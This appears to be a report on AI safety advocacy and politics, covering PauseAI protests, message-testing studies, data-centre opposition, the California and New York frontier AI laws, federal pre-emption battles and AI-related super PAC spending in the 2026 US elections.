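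PauseAI UK had estimated that its protests doubled in size roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February, they would have reached about 700 by late November, so the actual growth was somewhat faster. At the same rate, a march of a million would still be almost six years away, which helps explain why the chapter's scenario for such a march includes a catastrophe.

### Extinction or nearer harms?

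Some critics think PauseAI would attract more people if it talked less about extinction. Their best evidence is a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. The researchers registered their design in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The scale appears to be relative to the top harm, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

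An earlier test had similar results. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children did best and extinction did worst. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Another possible reason is that extinction has no victims yet whom a campaigner could describe. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues found that stories about an individual victim of AI raised concern more than statistics did.

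Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should organise people around everyday harms, and that this would create demand for broader rules on AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* pointed out that the climate movement did something similar when it tied traffic pollution to long-term warming. Britain's Online Safety Act is another partial precedent, though the route to it also began with a visible harm. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on social media, helped build support for a law that covers far more than that material.

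PauseAI UK already campaigns on nearer harms to some extent, calling job losses and autonomous weapons important in themselves and a "stepping stone" to concern about extinction. It refuses to lead with existing harms because it fears that its demands would weaken to match them, and it values a name that commits it to a pause. ControlAI talks only about extinction for a similar reason, and polls on what worries people about AI make this fear reasonable. There is less support for the opposite fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

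It is uncertain how well the trial predicts real protest. It measured more than opinions, since over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but signing a petition takes far less time than marching. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, Social Change Lab itself listed the risk that messages that work in an experiment would fail outside it. The trial also took place before the summer's incidents, and its ranking may have changed when AI researchers began warning on the news about extinction.

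Events in late 2026 offer little support for the critics' view. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* had led with misinformation, surveillance and the environment. Mills reported hundreds of marchers, fewer than the 1,000 at PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier. Two rough counts aren't enough to settle the question, but a focus on present harms did not guarantee a bigger crowd.

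### Data centres

Opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, has achieved much more than protests against AI itself. By spring 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were fighting planned sites. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition with about 1,800 signatures ended a project. Some town meetings had to move outdoors because so many people came. A Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities.

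These campaigns meet Arnold's conditions for voters to punish a politician. Residents notice the noise or expect higher water and electricity bills, can trace these problems to a planning decision, and know which local officials will make it. They also have a deadline to act and a realistic chance of winning. A campaign for a treaty to pause frontier AI has none of these features, and no single local official or MP could deliver the treaty.

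But blocking a data centre is different from passing a law on frontier AI. The developer can often build somewhere else, and a planning authority has no say over how a company trains or tests its models. Many of the residents do not object to AI itself. The King's Cross march suggests that PauseAI could recruit some of them, but their success is stronger evidence that people will act against a local nuisance than that they support a pause.

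### Can small protests change opinion or policy?

Research on other causes suggests that protests can make an issue more salient, which is what AI regulation most lacks. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a British trial that used 100 real news articles about disruptive protests. The trial compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not. Readers were more likely to mention the environment as an important issue, and most of the other effects on their attitudes were favourable. The trial measured only immediate reactions, which may fade, and covered only protests that had made the national news.

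Protests can also affect elections. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. They compared places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry, since rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to politics. Dry places had larger rallies, and Republicans received more votes there in 2010. The rallies seem to have worked partly by building local organisations, which supports PauseAI's emphasis on chapters. But they drew hundreds of thousands of people in total, so much smaller protests may not have the same effect.

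The size of a protest also matters to politicians. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) showed Belgian politicians television reports of a demonstration, altered to vary the crowd's apparent size, unity and other features. The politicians responded most to size and unity. PauseAI was weak on both in February, when a few hundred people marched for several different causes. The November rally had a single demand and more people, though still few by the standards of national politics.

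Even an unsuccessful radical group might help moderate groups by making the moderates' demands look reasonable, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed Britons before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth. However, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2020) found that extreme tactics such as blocking roads reduced support for the movements that used them.

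In experiments by Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022), radical tactics increased support for a moderate group in the same movement, but radical goals alone did not. PauseAI has a radical goal, but it commits itself to non-violence and uses a measured tone. It is therefore unlikely to scare many people away from AI regulation, but these findings give little reason to expect it to make lawmakers readier to accept other groups' narrower bills.

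## What have Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation won in American law?

Encode co-sponsored the first American state law on frontier AI safety, which California adopted in September 2025, and supported a similar law, which New York adopted in December. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined the campaign that stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws in 2025. All of this happened before the incidents of summer 2026. But both state laws lost their strongest provisions before governors signed them.

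### Narrow bills and broad coalitions

Encode and ARI ask for much less than ControlAI or PauseAI. They put each request into a named bill, so legislators have to vote on it and voters can see what their representative did. This meets one of the conditions Arnold thought necessary for voters to punish anyone. The two groups also look for allies, such as parents, unions, musicians and state officials, who want the same bill for other reasons.

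Polls help Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that opposing regulation is risky. In November 2025, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found that opponents of a federal ban on state AI laws outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at age 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Voters rejected it. The group, then called Encode Justice, received early money from a fund for young technology campaigners whose backers included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropy. Its 2024 platform, *AI 2030*, covered both present harms, such as disinformation, and catastrophic risks, so the group could work with people who worried about only one of the two.

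Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and Pentagon official, leads ARI, which started work in 2024. It lobbies both parties on current harms, national security and the risks of more advanced systems. Neither ARI nor Encode has to name its donors publicly. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, wrote that AI safety groups in general had been well funded for years, and named Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, as one funder.

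### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill that a legislator introduces. The sponsor helps to write the text, finds witnesses and lobbies for votes. In 2024 Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to test these models, be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

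OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about safety, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

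Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice closely, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns.

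| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
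| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Encode deserves real credit for SB 53. It sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, and it had kept working on the subject after Newsom vetoed the first bill. The expert report that made SB 53 acceptable to Newsom also existed only because the first bill had reached his desk. But Wiener chose to try again, and Newsom's experts largely determined how far SB 53 could go.

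The companies' position had changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, objected more mildly this time, asking Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's rules. The largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so the law mostly turned voluntary promises into legal duties. The change was modest, but it meant that a developer could now break the law by failing to follow its own plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its plan called for. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

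### OpenAI's subpoena

While SB 53 was before the legislature in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI. The subpoena, part of OpenAI's court case against Elon Musk, demanded documents about Musk's possible involvement with Encode as well as private messages about SB 53. Calvin made this public in October, after the bill became law, and accused OpenAI of using the case to intimidate its critics. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

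Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side against OpenAI's restructuring, and that the company wanted to know who was behind it. That could justify questions about Musk and funding, but it is a weak reason to ask for messages about a state bill. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other non-profits that had criticised the restructuring, so Encode's lobbying was probably not the only reason for the demand. The episode shows that OpenAI took Encode seriously as an opponent, but it is not evidence that Encode changed any votes.

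### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act. In June 2025 it passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Despite those margins, Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed to replace most of the act with the wording of SB 53. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but they lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the fines. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

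SB 53 therefore made a New York law easier for Hochul to sign, because large developers already had to meet similar rules in California, but it also gave her a weaker model to copy. Encode and ARI both supported the RAISE Act, but so did parents' groups and other technology campaigners, and the two legislators did the negotiating. Encode probably had more influence through the Californian text it had helped to write than through its lobbying in Albany.

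### The fight over pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban drew so little notice that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about it. Encode and ARI lobbied against the ban in the Senate, alongside a much larger group of opponents. Forty state attorneys general had signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors later signed another.

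The decisive senator was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights, then abandoned it because it could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose.

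Republican leaders tried again that autumn in the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December after similar objections. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The order also directed officials to propose to Congress a single national standard that would leave state child-safety laws in place.

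Arguments about children, artists and states' rights did more than fear of advanced AI to defeat pre-emption in 2025. Blackburn, the governors and the attorneys general mostly made these arguments, and the exception in Trump's order suggests that the White House regarded child safety as its weakest point. Encode and ARI had chosen to work with these allies, so the result supports their strategy. It is weaker evidence that legislators wanted to protect laws like SB 53.

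That distinction mattered in the next federal proposal. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act much better than a law on chatbots for children, so an ally who cared only about children would have less reason to fight the bill.

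The coalition stayed together at first. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates objected and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, even though it included twice-yearly audits of the main AI companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

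Still, the terms had improved for safety campaigners. The 2025 ban offered states nothing in exchange for their laws, while the June 2026 draft offered federal duties on catastrophic risk, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The offer grew again after the break-in. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The state laws gave Congress a reason to offer concessions before the incidents, and the incidents probably led it to offer more.

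### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill would let a court halt a model for 45 days. But the government would first have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

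*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Bores also criticized the draft. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that it put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered that a company's opening offer shows what compromise it would accept. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

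The draft was awkward for ARI and Encode because it came from a company that had been on their side. It proposed overriding state laws in return for limited federal duties, a bad trade for groups that had spent two years winning and defending those laws. It was even more awkward for Carson because Anthropic was the largest known donor to the election network he helped run. None of the federal drafts had become law by the November elections, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect.

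### Money in the 2026 elections

Carson founded that network, Public First, in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They were responding to Leading the Future, a network that had launched in August with about $100 million and wanted light regulation under one national law. Both networks work through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

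Leading the Future's main donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together, according to filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Curi reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of the same size, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

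*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit arm of Carson's network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company's terms bar spending its money on elections, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself. Even with that restriction, Anthropic's $40 million for advertising and lobbying can free other donors to pay for campaigns.

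Super PACs favouring AI safety rules spent $44.4 million on candidates, while the industry's super PACs, which favour light regulation, spent $27.9 million, according to Gage's count from federal filings. Sataua used another tracker, which put the total at $79 million across 68 seats, probably because it included more committees. AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors gave a larger sum, over $180 million, to super PACs and to non-profits that need not name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

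The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in which Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge put their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had shown that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in attacks, and legislators elsewhere may have noticed. But its spending did not put an opponent of regulation in Congress, and Bores lost even though Public First spent much more.

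Leading the Future then became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. White (2026) argued in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that super PACs back likely winners partly to improve their success rates. The network did badly in competitive races, where the Republicans it backed lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. It and an allied committee had spent $3.2 million in South Carolina alone according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports.

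Public First's results depended almost entirely on party. All four Democrats whom Gage listed won, including Wiener, who will bring his experience with SB 1047 and SB 53 to Congress. Of its five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer.

Every candidate whom two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed in the general election lost, but it is hard to credit AI money with the outcome because nearly all of those candidates were Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. However, a swing towards Democrats cannot explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

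In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, though more cited other issues, including the cost of living and government corruption (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*). Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of that 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than frontier AI.

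The elections also made the cause look more partisan, which is a problem for groups that work with both parties. Before the vote, AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Leading the Future told Curi that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. It would also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and most of the Republicans Public First had backed had just lost.
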